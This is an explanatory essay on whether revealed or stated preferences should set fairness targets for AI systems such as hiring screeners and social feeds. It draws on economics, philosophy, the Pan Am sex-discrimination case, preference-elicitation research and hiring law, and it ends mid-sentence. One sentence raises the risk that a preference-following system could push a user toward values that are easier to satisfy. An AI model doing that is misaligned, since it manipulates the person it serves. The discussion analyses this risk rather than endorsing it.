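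Developers also have to decide how much each annotator's answer should count. Counting every answer equally gives more influence to the groups that supply the most annotators. In the combined data, 377 annotators were non-white Democratic men aged 38 or over, while only five were non-white Republican women of that age. Agis Lerner and colleagues trained a separate model for each demographic group and combined the models' predictions by vote. Compared with a single model trained on everyone's answers, this significantly improved predictions for nine of 24 combinations of gender, race, age and politics, and did not significantly worsen them for any. Voting by group, like the food charity's division of votes among staff, donors and recipients, changes whose views prevail but does not resolve the disagreement.

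### Inferring values instead of copying behavior

A system that copies people's behavior may also copy their mistakes. Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan argue in *The inversion problem* (2024) that algorithms should infer people's mental states instead of only predicting their behavior. "Inversion" here means starting with a person's choice and trying to recover the values, beliefs and habits that together produced it. *Behavior Latticing* (2026), a paper about inferring users' motivations, cites their argument.

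People often consider whether someone's choice reflects a preference or a mistake. A colleague who sees a manager reject a good applicant might wonder whether she read the whole résumé. If she had skipped the second page, the colleague would not conclude that she disliked the applicant, and would expect her to decide differently after reading it. A program that only predicts her decisions does not need to distinguish dislike from incomplete reading until her circumstances change.

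Computer scientists have worked on a version of this problem called *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a program infers an agent's goals from its behavior. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) notes that the problem is underspecified, because different goals can explain the same behavior, and that most solutions assume the program already has information about the agent's surroundings. For the caseworkers in St. Louis, that information would include which beds were free each night.

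Agan and colleagues suggest two ways to get the extra information for a feed. In the first, the company asks a small sample of users how much they want to see various posts, then learns which kinds of post get more or fewer clicks than the ratings predict. It uses this to correct everyone's rankings. The company doesn't need to decide in advance which groups might face bias, because the correction can pick up any kind of content that people click on too much or too little. But this assumes the ratings are correct. Agan and colleagues call people's slower, more considered choices "preferences" for convenience, and acknowledge that nobody can know a person's true preferences for certain.

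Their second method compares two behaviors, one more automatic than the other, instead of relying on ratings. Suppose, with invented figures, that posts from other groups get 6 points fewer likes and 3 points fewer comments than own-group posts, and that bias simply adds to any real difference in what users want to see. If bias affects likes three times as much as comments, it accounts for 4.5 points of the gap in likes, and the other 1.5 points reflect a real preference. If it affects likes only twice as much, bias accounts for all 6 points and users have no preference between the groups. The company could survey users about how automatic liking and commenting feel, but it couldn't learn from their answers whether the right ratio was two or three.

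Better predictions won't settle the matter either. In the earlier example, a utility of 2 with a bias of 0.4 and a utility of 1.2 with no bias predict the same hurried clicks, so a company that tests its models on those clicks can't tell which explanation is right. But the correct ranking of posts depends on the explanation. If an own-group post has a utility of 1.5, the other group's post should go above it under the first explanation and below it under the second. To choose between them, the company needs evidence that ordinary clicks don't provide, which it could collect by, for example, varying the names on posts at random, giving people more time or asking them what they want to see.

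## Which kind of preference has more authority

Even if the company ran those experiments and learned how much of each click came from bias, it would still have to decide whether the feed should follow what people click on or what they say they want to see. An employer who buys a screening program faces a similar decision. The Milwaukee callbacks support a different design than the telephone answers do, and he would still have to choose between the designs even if he knew why the callbacks and answers differ.

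A preference has *authority* over a design if the fact that people hold it is itself a reason to build the system that way. A diner's taste for strong coffee has authority over what the waiter should bring her. A jury, by contrast, uses testimony as evidence of what happened, and disregards it if the witness was mistaken. Much of the disagreement about fairness preferences is over whether they are reasons in themselves, like the diner's taste, or evidence about what is fair, like testimony.

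### The argument for following choices

The case for revealed preferences goes roughly like this:

1. A rule of fairness costs somebody something, such as money, time or a job.
2. A choice with real consequences shows how much of that cost a person will accept, and a survey answer doesn't.
3. A rule should rest on trade-offs that people really accept.
4. So when people's choices and answers differ, a system should follow their choices.

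Few writers defend all four steps together, but many economists have held that choices are the only proper evidence of what people want. Murray Rothbard took this view in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*. He accepted that desires motivate action, but thought economists should deduce particular desires only from what people do. Beck distinguishes this claim about evidence from the stronger claim that a preference is just a pattern in someone's choices.

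Relying on revealed preferences also has practical advantages for AI systems. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, describes a system that observes people, works out what they are aiming for and helps them get it. It can respond in real time without waiting for instructions, and it learns from data it already has. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), developers already rely on this approach when they give users what the users' clicks suggest they want.

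The argument is right that people can state a preference without committing to anything. An employer who told Pager's interviewer that he would probably hire Chad risked nothing, while one who called a tester back had to find time to interview him. But many records treated as revealed preferences, such as clicks that take a fraction of a second, require no more of the chooser than a survey answer does.

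A choice may also harm someone other than the person making it. When an employer passes over a qualified black applicant, the applicant loses the most. The employer's decision shows what trade-off he will accept on the applicant's behalf, and that kind of acceptance would not justify a rule.

### Choosing without preferring

In a 1973 article and again in *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen criticized the practice of inferring people's preferences from their choices. He points out in *Rational Fools* that if economists define utility by a person's choices, anyone who chooses consistently will appear to be maximizing her own utility, even a "raving altruist". He thought this approach presumed too little, because there are other ways to learn what people prefer, such as asking them. He also thought it presumed too much, because a choice may be a compromise among several considerations,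 and the chooser's own welfare may be only one of them.

Sen's main example of such a consideration is *commitment*, which he distinguishes from sympathy in a passage quoted in *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012). If you try to stop torture because hearing about it makes you ill, you are acting from sympathy. If hearing about it doesn't make you any worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to act, you are acting from commitment. A manager acts from commitment if she would love to work with her friend's son but hires a better-qualified stranger because she thinks that is fair. Someone who saw only the hire might conclude that she preferred the stranger's company.

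A defender of revealed preference can reply that fairness is one more thing the manager wants. Fehr and Schmidt's formula treats fairness this way by subtracting a penalty for inequality from a player's payoff. Sen answers that a single ranking then has to represent the manager's welfare, morals and conduct, although these can differ. He suggested that people also have *rankings of rankings*. Someone who says "I wish I liked vegetarian food more" prefers a ranking of meals that isn't her own. The manager may likewise notice that she warms to applicants who resemble her, and wish she didn't.

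This suggests which of the manager's rankings a screening program should copy. But her hiring record shows only the ranking she acts on. Sen concluded that evidence of commitment can't come from observed choices alone and has to include introspection and discussion.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman goes further in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000), calling the notion of revealed preference unclear and saying economists should abandon it. He thinks they rightly wanted testable theories but wrongly took this to rule out mentioning mental states. The problem is easy to see in games, where a player's choice depends on what she expects from others. In the ultimatum game, for example, a generous offer can depend on what the proposer expects the other player to accept.

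In a later essay, Hausman (2024) defends the view that a preference is a *total* comparative evaluation, covering everything the person thinks relevant. By that definition, the manager who hires the stranger prefers to hire him, but on Sen's account she may be acting against her preference. Much of this disagreement is about how to use the word "preference", and on either account an observer can't tell her reason from the choice alone.

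One way to try to avoid the problem is to accept the bolder claim that preferences just are patterns in choices. Beck reports a standard objection, that preferences then couldn't explain choices, since nothing can cause itself. "I ordered the falafel because I prefer it" would mean "I ordered it because I order it". If such a preference can't explain a choice, it can hardly justify one. An employer who says that a program should call back fewer black applicants because employers prefer it would be saying only that the program should do what employers do.

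Beck also discusses a defense by the philosopher Johanna Thoma, who argues that economists can do their work without opening the "black box" of the mind. He replies that they can leave the details of psychology aside and still treat preferences as mental states. Thoma's defense doesn't help in choosing a fairness target, because it is about how to predict and explain behavior. Correctly predicting that employers will discriminate, for example, is no reason to help them do it.

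### Preferences that adapt to bad options

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster describes *adaptive preferences*, which people form by lowering their wants to fit what they can get, as the fox in the fable does when it decides that the grapes it can't reach are sour. Gabriel quotes Sen's similar observation that people who have had little opportunity and little hope may be more easily reconciled to deprivation than those who grew up in better circumstances.

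Suppose that 40 of 100 qualified women in a town would like to be managers, but local firms rarely promote women. Half of the 40 gradually lose interest, so only 20 apply. A program that learns from these applications will show management jobs to women half as often as their original ambitions would warrant. The women will then have fewer chances and may lower their ambitions further.

Asking the women what they want wouldn't solve this, because the 20 who lost interest would sincerely say that they don't want to be managers. Gabriel makes the same point about AI systems, arguing that even those that combine preferences with expressed intentions could act on data that reflects entrenched discrimination. So adaptation counts against both stated and revealed preferences. A researcher might learn more from similar women in a town where firms do promote women, though she would have to assume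 that the two groups started out with similar ambitions.

Discounting every preference that has adjusted to circumstances would be a mistake. Elster contrasted the fox in the fable of the sour grapes, whose wants change without his noticing, with someone who decides after reflection to care less about what she can't have. A woman who has thought about management and chosen a quieter job may resent being corrected by a program.

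### Pan Am's passengers

If people's conduct determined what is fair, discrimination would be fair whenever people practiced it. A firm that rejected every black applicant would reveal a preference for doing so, and a program that copied the firm would be fair by definition. Counting everyone's choices would still give the rejected applicants little weight, because they have few choices to record, while employers and customers make many.

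American courts faced a version of this argument after Celio Diaz applied to be a flight attendant with Pan Am in 1967. The airline hired only women and turned him down, and he sued under the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The trial court sided with Pan Am. It found that passengers overwhelmingly preferred stewardesses and relied on a psychiatrist's testimony that women were better at meeting passengers' psychological needs. It also found that sex was the best available first test of whether an applicant would do the job well.

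An appeals court reversed the decision. The Act allows an employer to hire by sex only when sex is a "bona fide occupational qualification" that is reasonably necessary to the business. Judge Tuttle (1971), in *Celio Diaz v. Pan American World Airways*, read this to mean that an employer may hire only one sex only if hiring both would undermine the essence of the business. The essence of an airline is to carry people safely, and reassuring and courteous service was "tangential" to that. Men could clearly help carry people safely, since Pan Am already had 283 male stewards on some of its foreign flights.

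Tuttle wrote that it would be "totally anomalous" to let customers' preferences and prejudices decide the matter, because those were largely what the Act was meant to overcome. The court allowed customer preference to count only if the company couldn't otherwise perform its primary function.

Pan Am replied that its passengers weren't thinking in stereotypes, and that women were better at the softer parts of the job. The court didn't need to decide whether this was true. Even if most men would do badly at those parts, Pan Am could test each applicant for the relevant skills but could not exclude all men. The court also didn't say whether passengers had expressed their preference in a survey or by buying tickets, and its reasoning doesn't depend on which it was. The rule would be even stricter for race, which the Act's exception doesn't cover.

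A program trained on Pan Am's hiring records might have predicted passengers' satisfaction very well, but it would also have rejected Diaz. The case can't prove that this would have been unfair, since a court decides only what the law requires. But Tuttle's reasoning contains an argument that also applies outside the law: showing that many people hold a preference doesn't answer the complaint that it treats people unjustly.

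### The argument for following answers

Some of the passengers who preferred stewardesses had probably also supported the Civil Rights Act. The philosopher Mark Sagoff would not have found this odd. In *The Economy of the Earth* (1988) and earlier essays, he argued that people sometimes act as consumers, who pursue what they want for themselves, and sometimes as citizens, who judge what their community ought to do. He had asked his students about a plan to build a ski resort in a Californian wilderness. Many would have enjoyed the resort and did not want to visit the wilderness, but they still thought it would be wrong to build there. Adding up what they would pay to ski would not have captured their judgement that the plan was wrong.

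Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, drew a related distinction between a person's *subjective* and *ethical* preferences. Her subjective preferences are the ones she actually has, on whatever basis, while her ethical preferences are the ones she would have if she considered only impersonal reasons. She can find her ethical preferences by imagining that she has an equal chance of being each person the decision affects.

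These distinctions suggest an argument for stated preferences:

1. People can judge from a personal standpoint or from an impartial one.
2. Rules about how to treat other people call for the impartial standpoint.
3. Purchases, clicks and callbacks mostly express the personal standpoint, and survey answers about strangers mostly express the impartial one.
4. So stated preferences have more authority over a fairness target.

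The weak point in this argument is the link between stated preferences and impartiality. Sagoff's and Harsanyi's arguments favor impartial spectators over people with a stake in the outcome, whether the spectators answer a questionnaire or divide real money. Neither was comparing what people say with what they do. A voter makes a real choice while acting as a citizen, and a job applicant who says how she would like a firm to treat her has a personal stake in the answer.

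According to *Amartya Sen's commitments*, Sen thought that Harsanyi's two sets of preferences improved on a single set but gave no basis for choosing between them when they conflict. Sagoff's partial answer is that the choice depends on what the decision is about. The diner's personal taste should settle her choice of coffee, while the citizen's judgement should settle a rule that binds other people.

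Personal preferences also come back into Harsanyi's theory by another route, because an impartial person has to know how much each outcome matters to those it affects. Harsanyi proved a theorem about this, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, apply to AI. Suppose that each person's preferences, and the AI system's, obey the standard axioms of expected utility, and that everyone shares the same beliefs. Suppose also that the system must prefer *x* to *y* whenever every person does. The value it puts on an outcome must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

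*U* = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ

*Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* notes that the theorem allows some people's preferences to have more weight than others'. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, reasoning that someone who might turn out to be anybody should assign the same probability to being each person.

Suppose an all-female crew is worth 1 unit to each of 100 passengers and means a loss of 8 units for each of 10 rejected men. With equal weights, the passengers gain 100 and the men lose 80, so the ban on men produces a net gain of 20. Doubling the weight on the men would reverse the result, but nothing in the formula justifies doubling it. The formula also assumes that one man's 8 units are comparable with a passenger's 1, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say needs a moral justification that utility theory can't provide. In *Individual preferences and social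 justice*, de Vita argues that satisfying preferences is the wrong foundation for judgements about social justice, and that comparing how well people are doing requires a standard independent of what they want.

### What can go wrong with answers

Stated preferences have faults of their own. Respondents may know little about the subject, and many answer hard cases differently when researchers ask again. They may also be prejudiced. Most of the hotel and restaurant owners who answered LaPiere's letters said they would refuse Chinese guests, so a rule based on their answers would have been worse than one based on their conduct.

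A rule may also fail because nobody will pay for it. Suppose ten lenders adopt a fairer scoring program that adds $30 a year to the cost of each loan, and 70 percent of borrowers say they approve. An eleventh lender then opens without the program, and most borrowers switch to save the $30. A defender of revealed preference would say the borrowers never really wanted the fairer program.

Sagoff would disagree. He wrote that he loved his car and hated the bus, but voted for politicians who promised to tax gasoline to pay for public transport. These positions are consistent, because his own driving made almost no difference to the buses, while the tax would apply to everyone. The borrowers may similarly want a rule that covers all eleven lenders, but see little point in paying for it alone. Their switching shows that the ten lenders can't rely on goodwill, which suggests the rule would have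 to be required by law. It is only weak evidence that people think the rule is unfair.

### Repairing preferences before counting them

If raw preferences have these faults, one response is to correct them. The political philosopher Robert Goodin called this *laundering* in a 1986 essay. Laundering removes objectionable preferences before anyone adds them up, whereas rights block some of the results that preferences would otherwise produce. Goodin argued that the reason to count people's preferences is respect for people, which is also a reason not to count preferences that show contempt for others. Harsanyi had come to a similar view by 1982, when, in a chapter for Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond*, he excluded malice, envy and other antisocial preferences from the sum.

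In the airline example, laundering would remove the passengers' 100 units and leave the men's loss of 80, so the ban would fail. But somebody has to decide that the passengers' preference is objectionable, and Pan Am said it was a reasonable wish for good service. Ticket sales could not show the motive, because passengers who wanted reassurance would have bought the same tickets as those who thought serving drinks was women's work.

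Developers could try to avoid controversy by correcting only mistakes, asking what people would want if they were informed and reasoned well. This would help with employers who discriminate because of a mistaken belief, but not with those who have a taste for discrimination. Gabriel draws on the philosopher David Hume to argue that full information and good reasoning are compatible with any aim, including harming others. He adds that a developer who corrects people's preferences is no longer just observing them. Someone has to decide which corrections to make, and those decisions then have much of the authority that the preferences were supposed to have.

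Another response is to have people make choices that have real consequences but in which they have no personal stake, as Almås and colleagues did with their spectators. This addresses the complaint that survey answers have no consequences, but not the complaint about costs, because spectators spend other people's money. A defender of revealed preference might say that spectators are generous or strict only because it costs them nothing.

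Spectators have nothing to lose, but that is a reason to discount their choices only when predicting what people will sacrifice. It is an advantage when judging what is fair between two strangers, which is why courts don't let judges hear cases about their own property. Spectators can still be prejudiced, though, and one may favor workers of her own race even if she gains nothing by it.

Researchers can also give people information and time for discussion before asking what they prefer. Luo and colleagues took a step toward this with their two-hour sessions on credit scoring. Discussion can expose a factual error or make someone defend a preference to the people it would harm, which neither a callback record nor a quick survey can do. But the organizers still choose the information, and confident speakers can sway a group. And if 50 people change their minds after a weekend of discussion,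 the millions who weren't there haven't consented to the result and may see it as somebody else's opinion.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people's values sometimes drift, or change when people deliberately adopt a new way of life, without becoming better informed. An AI system that follows a person's informed preferences would still have to choose between her old values and her new ones, and more information wouldn't settle the choice. The system could also push her toward whichever values are easier to satisfy.

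If preferences are to guide a fairness target, informed judgements about how to treat other people should have the most authority. It seems to matter less whether such a judgement comes from a survey or a real decision, since Hufe and Weishaar's respondents divided real and hypothetical salaries in almost the same way. Choices made with a personal stake are better suited to showing what burdens a rule will impose and who will try to avoid it.

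### Why no preference may be enough

Gabriel doubts that any kind of preference could settle the matter. His argument goes back to an old distinction between facts and values:

1. What people prefer, choose or believe is a fact about them.
2. People can be mistaken about what is right.
3. So no collection of such facts is enough to show what an AI system ought to do.

He concludes that AI "cannot be made ethical just by learning from people's existing choices". Developers who train on examples of conduct instead of writing down moral principles still have to decide whose conduct to include.

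Gabriel cites the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars. Visitors saw a car with failed brakes and decided whom it should kill. In 2018, Edmond Awad and colleagues reported results from about 40 million decisions by people around the world. On average, people preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also tended to spare people of higher social status. Another group, which included some of the same researchers, used answers from 1.3 million visitors to build a program that decided such cases by a simulated vote.

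The experiment drew several objections. The year before the results appeared, a German government commission on automated driving had ruled out choosing between victims based on personal features such as age or sex. If the commission was right, even 40 million answers in favor of saving the young don't make it permissible to program a car that way. The design may also have produced some of the preferences, because visitors had to choose one group or the other. When the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray let people say the car should treat everyone equally, most did.

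Awad's team argued that policymakers should know what the public thinks, because people who reject the cars' ethics may refuse to buy the cars or share the road with them. They did not claim that policymakers should obey the public. Their argument is compatible with Gabriel's, since the public's answers are evidence of which rules people will accept, and a rule that people accept may still be wrong.

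Even if preferences can't decide how AI systems should behave, Gabriel doesn't want developers to decide by picking the moral theory they think is true, because reasonable people disagree about such theories and would have to live under someone else's. He borrows the political philosopher John Rawls's idea of an *overlapping consensus*, in which people agree on principles for a particular purpose but keep their different reasons for accepting them. His leading example is human rights, which some people support because they think human life is sacred and others because they think rights promote welfare. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) similarly concludes that AI systems should follow principles that are widely endorsed by the people they affect.

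Endorsing a principle has a different effect from stating a preference, though the two may look alike because people usually endorse a principle by saying so. When preferences are added up, 100 passengers can outvote 10 rejected men. If a principle also requires the men's agreement, it has to be one they could accept, and they would be unlikely to accept a ban on hiring men.

People who agree on the word "fairness" may still mean different things by it. Gabriel cites a review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, which found that the guidelines converged on "justice and fairness" and four other principles but disagreed substantially about what they mean. Some people apply fairness only to procedures, such as whether a program is free of bias, while others apply it to who ends up better off. This is roughly the disagreement between people who want a program to ignore group membership and people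 who want demographic parity.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues base more specific standards on a system's role. They argue that people construct preferences from deeper reasons and values, so a system shouldn't treat preferences as basic. They accept that preferences are a reasonable guide for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against price. For anything broader, they think a system should meet standards that suit its role and that everyone with an interest in the system should negotiate and agree on. A good assistant, for example, respects the values of the person it helps but may refuse if that person asks it to harm someone.

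They argue that developers already do this without describing it that way. Annotators who compare a chatbot's answers are usually judging whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, not reporting what they would enjoy reading. Their preferences are therefore testimony about a standard, and developers use them to teach the system an approximation of it.

If so, there is no reason to count everyone's testimony equally. Suppose 10 of 100 annotators belong to a minority and object to a demeaning joke about it, while the other 90 see nothing wrong with the joke. A majority vote would teach the system that the joke is harmless. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving priority to the people whom the harm affects most, partly because they are likely to know more about it. In cases of serious disagreement, a developer might follow the person who objects most strongly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues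 treat these as practical methods for meeting a standard, which a developer should replace if others work better.

Under this approach, a hiring program should screen applicants as a good recruiter would, whatever the firm's records or its managers' survey answers suggest. A good recruiter judges applicants on evidence that bears on the job and doesn't turn them away because the manager or the customers dislike their race.

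But the standards for a role can also be prejudiced. In 1967, many people in the airline business would have said that a good flight attendant was a young woman. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that social norms can be oppressive, so they require that the people affected agree to the standard. That would have given men like Diaz a chance to object. If the airline and its passengers had settled the standard without them, it would have been no better a guide than the passengers' preferences.

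The role of a recruiter also settles only some questions of fairness. It rules out rejecting people for their race, but two conscientious recruiters could still disagree about whether to aim for equal opportunity or demographic parity.

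## Setting and checking a fairness target for a deployed system

Two recruiters who disagree about equal opportunity and demographic parity can each follow their own view, but a company that installs one screening program has to apply the same rule to all applicants. It has to decide whom to ask about fairness, what to ask them, and how to combine conflicting answers. Then it has to turn the result into a testable condition and check whether the program meets it.

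### Whom to ask, and about what

A design can fail because nobody consulted the people it would affect. *Soliciting Stakeholders’ Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool for setting school start times in Boston. Its designers wanted to spend less on buses, improve racial equity and suit the sleep patterns of students of different ages. They overlooked families with children at several schools, especially lower-income parents who couldn't change their working hours. The tool didn't get enough support, and Boston never adopted it. A general poll about fair start times might easily have missed this problem, because few people without children at several schools would think of it.

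Cheng and colleagues studied programs that help child-abuse hotline staff decide which reports to follow up, such as the one Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used since 2016. They interviewed 12 parents and social workers, who explained their reasoning as they compared cases. Participants first saw pairs of cases without the program's predictions, so they would form their own view of who should be treated alike. They then saw the predictions and pointed out any they thought unfair.

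As a group, the twelve participants slightly preferred equalised odds to demographic parity or to a program that ignores traits such as race. But in most scenarios they agreed little about whether two particular cases should get the same prediction. The sample is too small to show how common any of these views is. Still, a company that asks only about general rules may find more agreement than if it asked about real applicants.

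For the hiring program, the company could ask recruiters and past applicants from both groups, including rejected ones. Wang and colleagues found that being rejected lowers people's fairness ratings, so the company should ask them about other people's applications and do so before they learn their own results.

### Judgments about pairs of people

People who can't state a general rule can often recognize an unfair case. Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2021) use this ability in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* to train a program directly on a panel's judgments. Without deciding who should get the job or the loan, panel members compare pairs of people and choose one of four answers for each pair: the two should get the same outcome, the first should do at least as well as the second, the second should do at least as well as the first, or none of these is required.

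Each judgment becomes an inequality. Suppose a panel member thinks Noah should do at least as well as Mia, and write *h* for the chance that the program passes someone. Then

*h*(Mia) − *h*(Noah) ≤ *γ* + excess

where *γ* is a difference the company tolerates in any pair. If Mia has an 80 percent chance, Noah has a 60 percent chance and *γ* is 5 points, the excess is 15 points. If 60 percent of the panel made this judgment, the excess counts as 9 points. The company also sets a limit, *η*, on the average of these weighted excesses across all the pairs. The algorithm then looks for the program that makes the fewest errors within that limit.

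It does so by treating training as a game between two players. One sets a penalty for each judgment that the program violates and raises the penalty while the violation continues. The other retrains the program to minimize its errors plus the penalties. Jung and colleagues prove that the average of the resulting programs comes close to the best possible program, and that with enough data its fairness carries over to new people.

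In a test of the method, 43 undergraduates each saw 50 pairs of defendants from the COMPAS data and said whether a program should treat the two equally. The accuracy lost by following their judgments varied widely. For some students, the program could become much fairer with only slightly more errors, while for others it could do no better than a mixture of the most accurate program and random guessing. Students who wanted equal treatment for more pairs were generally harder to satisfy, but even among those who wanted it for about 16 pairs, the error rates of the resulting programs differed by nearly 8 percentage points.

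The students made 1,432 judgments. The most accurate program violated them by about 25 percent on average, which Jung and colleagues take to mean that roughly a quarter of the judgments caused all the difficulty. They warn against using the results to change COMPAS because it did not affect the students.

The method assumes the outcome data are correct. Here the outcome was a new arrest within two years, so if police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, the program will predict more crime from that group. The judgments can limit how far the program acts on this prediction, but they don't correct the data. People also can't express every complaint as a judgment, because a judgment can require that one person be treated at least as well as another, but not better. A program that gives everyone the same chance therefore satisfies every possible judgment, and only the goal of accuracy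 keeps the program from ignoring merit.

The choice of *η* also affects how much weight a minority's judgments get. If *η* is zero, the program must satisfy every judgment, even one made by a single panel member. If *η* is large, the program can violate a judgment made by one member in twenty with very little penalty, even if that member is the only one from the group in question. The food charity's algorithm handled disagreement differently, by giving each kind of participant a fixed share of the votes.

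### Assuming what a group prefers

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification*, don't ask anyone what they prefer. They assume that a group prefers whichever program gives the largest share of its members a good outcome, and define two conditions:

- *Preferred treatment*: no group would get more good outcomes under the rule that the program uses for another group.
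- *Preferred impact*: every group gets at least as many good outcomes as it would under a given program that satisfies parity.

The first condition comes from the economics of fair division, where a division is "envy-free" if nobody would rather have someone else's share. The second comes from bargaining theory. It treats parity as what each group would get if negotiations failed, and requires that no group end up with less. Both conditions are looser than parity, so they allow more accurate programs. Preferred treatment also allows separate rules for different groups, which can help when a test predicts performance well for women but not for men.

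The screening program as built uses one rule for everybody, so it automatically satisfies preferred treatment. It selects 50 people from group A and 38 from group B. Both groups do better than under the version that selects 30 from each, so by that comparison the program also satisfies preferred impact. But the version that selects 50 from each group also meets demographic parity, and group B gets 12 fewer places than under that version. Whether the program satisfies preferred impact therefore depends on which version of parity the company uses as its baseline.

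The assumed preference is also narrow. It fits a stakeholder who cares only about how many people in her group are selected, whether or not they are qualified. Many members of group B may object to a gap between the groups even if closing it would leave both with fewer places. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that individuals may disagree with their group's assumed preference, and that parity is sometimes the better goal.

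### Asking how much people mind inequality

In most systems that share out resources, participants say what they want and the designer decides what to maximize. In *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe propose letting participants influence the objective too. Each person reports how much she values each item, how much she minds being behind others (*α*), and how much she minds being ahead of them (*β*), as in Fehr and Schmidt's formula. The designer then maximizes the sum of everyone's satisfaction, after subtracting penalties for being behind or ahead.

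Suppose a firm has one day of a trainer's time to divide between Dana and Eli, and the full day is worth 10 units to Dana and 8 to Eli. A designer who maximizes total benefit gives Dana the whole day. But if Dana's *β* and Eli's *α* are both 0.1, the gap of 10 units reduces each person's satisfaction by 1 unit, and the total falls to 8. If Dana gets 44 percent of the day and Eli gets 56 percent, each gains about 4.4 units, so there is no gap and the total is about 8.9. The new objective therefore favors sharing, even though sharing produces 1.1 fewer units of ordinary benefit.

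Shirali and colleagues prove that this kind of loss rises at most in proportion to how much people dislike inequality, and that its upper limit doesn't grow with the number of participants. But in the worst case, one person's benefit shrinks by a factor close to the number of participants.

The method assumes that people know their own *α* and *β*, report them honestly and are well described by the formula. Even in the small example, Eli can gain by misreporting. If Eli doesn't mind being behind and says so, Dana gets the whole day, which yields 9 units of satisfaction. If Eli instead claims an *α* of 0.1, Eli gets more than half the day. Shirali and colleagues discuss ways to encourage honest reports, but their results are theoretical. The formula also doesn't cover the choices of impartial spectators.

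Their proofs also cover goods that can be divided, but an employer can't give an applicant part of an interview. Judgments about pairs of applicants suit hiring better because people compare others and don't have to put a number on their own feelings about inequality.

### What the law requires

Whatever people prefer, a hiring system has to obey the law. The US Civil Rights Act forbids employers to treat applicants differently because of race or sex. It also covers *disparate impact*, where a practice screens out one group disproportionately, even unintentionally. The employer can defend such a practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business, but can still lose if it refused a less harmful alternative. Since 1991 the Act has also banned employers from adjusting test scores, or using different cut-offs, by race or sex.

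Under the *four-fifths rule*, a rule of thumb from 1978 federal guidelines, agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of disparate impact if it is less than 80 percent of the highest group's rate. A smaller gap can still count as evidence if it is statistically significant, and a larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers.

Federal agencies are now retreating from disparate impact. *FTC pares back disparate impact* (Appel, 2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, cut back its use of the theory in August 2026. The commission argued that cases without discriminatory intent exceed its authority and effectively require companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

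The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law on job discrimination, has moved in the same direction. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on avoiding inadvertent discrimination in hiring. These appear to be the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. Colvin's (2026) *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* reports that the agency has also voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on best practices for screening applicants with a criminal history. That guidance covered the kind of decision that the Milwaukee employers faced.

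The agency is also filing fewer lawsuits. Littler (2026), an employment law firm, counted about 97 EEOC lawsuits on substantive issues in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, similar to the year before and part of a general decline. But agencies can't repeal a statute by withdrawing guidance. Applicants can still sue over disparate impact, and a later administration could resume enforcement, so an employer that drops its checks because agencies are enforcing less is taking a risk.

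New York City has enforced a law on automated hiring tools since July 2023. An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The auditor compares groups by sex, race and combinations of the two, dividing each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and keep using the tool, though anyone who sues could use that ratio as evidence.

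The European Union's AI Act classes systems that recruit or select workers as high-risk. Developers must manage risks, examine training data for bias, keep technical records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Employers must assign competent staff to that oversight, monitor the systems and tell people that they are being used on them. The Act doesn't require a particular fairness metric. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

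### Five answers for one screening program

The program as built selects 88 of 200 applicants. Suppose the company has 88 interview places and wants to know how the places would be filled under different targets. The first and fourth rows of this table use invented figures, one for a firm whose managers have favored group A and the other for a program that selects equally from both groups.

| Source of the target | Selected (A, B) | Selection ratio | Pass rate of the qualified (A, B) |
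|---|---|---|---|
| Past hiring | 58, 30 | 0.52 | 90%, 60% |
| Surveys | 50, 38 | 0.76 | 80%, 80% |
| Spectators who put the gap in qualifications down to merit | 50, 38 | 0.76 | 80%, 80% |
| Spectators who put it down to luck | 44, 44 | 1.00 | 72%, 90% |
| Four-fifths rule | 48, 40 | 0.83 | 80%, 80% |

A program that copies past hiring gives a qualified person in group B a much lower chance of being hired than one in group A. This conflicts with every other row in the table, and if the managers acted on group membership, the program would continue illegal discrimination.

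The surveys mostly favored treating similar people alike and keeping error rates equal, which the program as built does for qualified applicants. Nobody in Luo and colleagues' credit study chose plain demographic parity. Spectators' choices are harder to apply because they depended heavily on whether luck or merit caused the inequality. To use them, the company would first have to decide whether luck or merit explains group B's shortage of qualified applicants.

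The program needs only a small change to meet the four-fifths rule. Its ratio of selection rates is 0.76, just below the 0.8 threshold, and with numbers this small the gap between A and B isn't statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. Replacing two unqualified people selected from A with two unqualified people from B raises the ratio to 0.83, and no qualified applicant loses a place.

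But the company can't legally make that swap by giving B a lower cut-off. Suppose it uses one rule that passes a share *t* of the qualified and *f* of the unqualified in both groups. To satisfy the four-fifths rule, it needs

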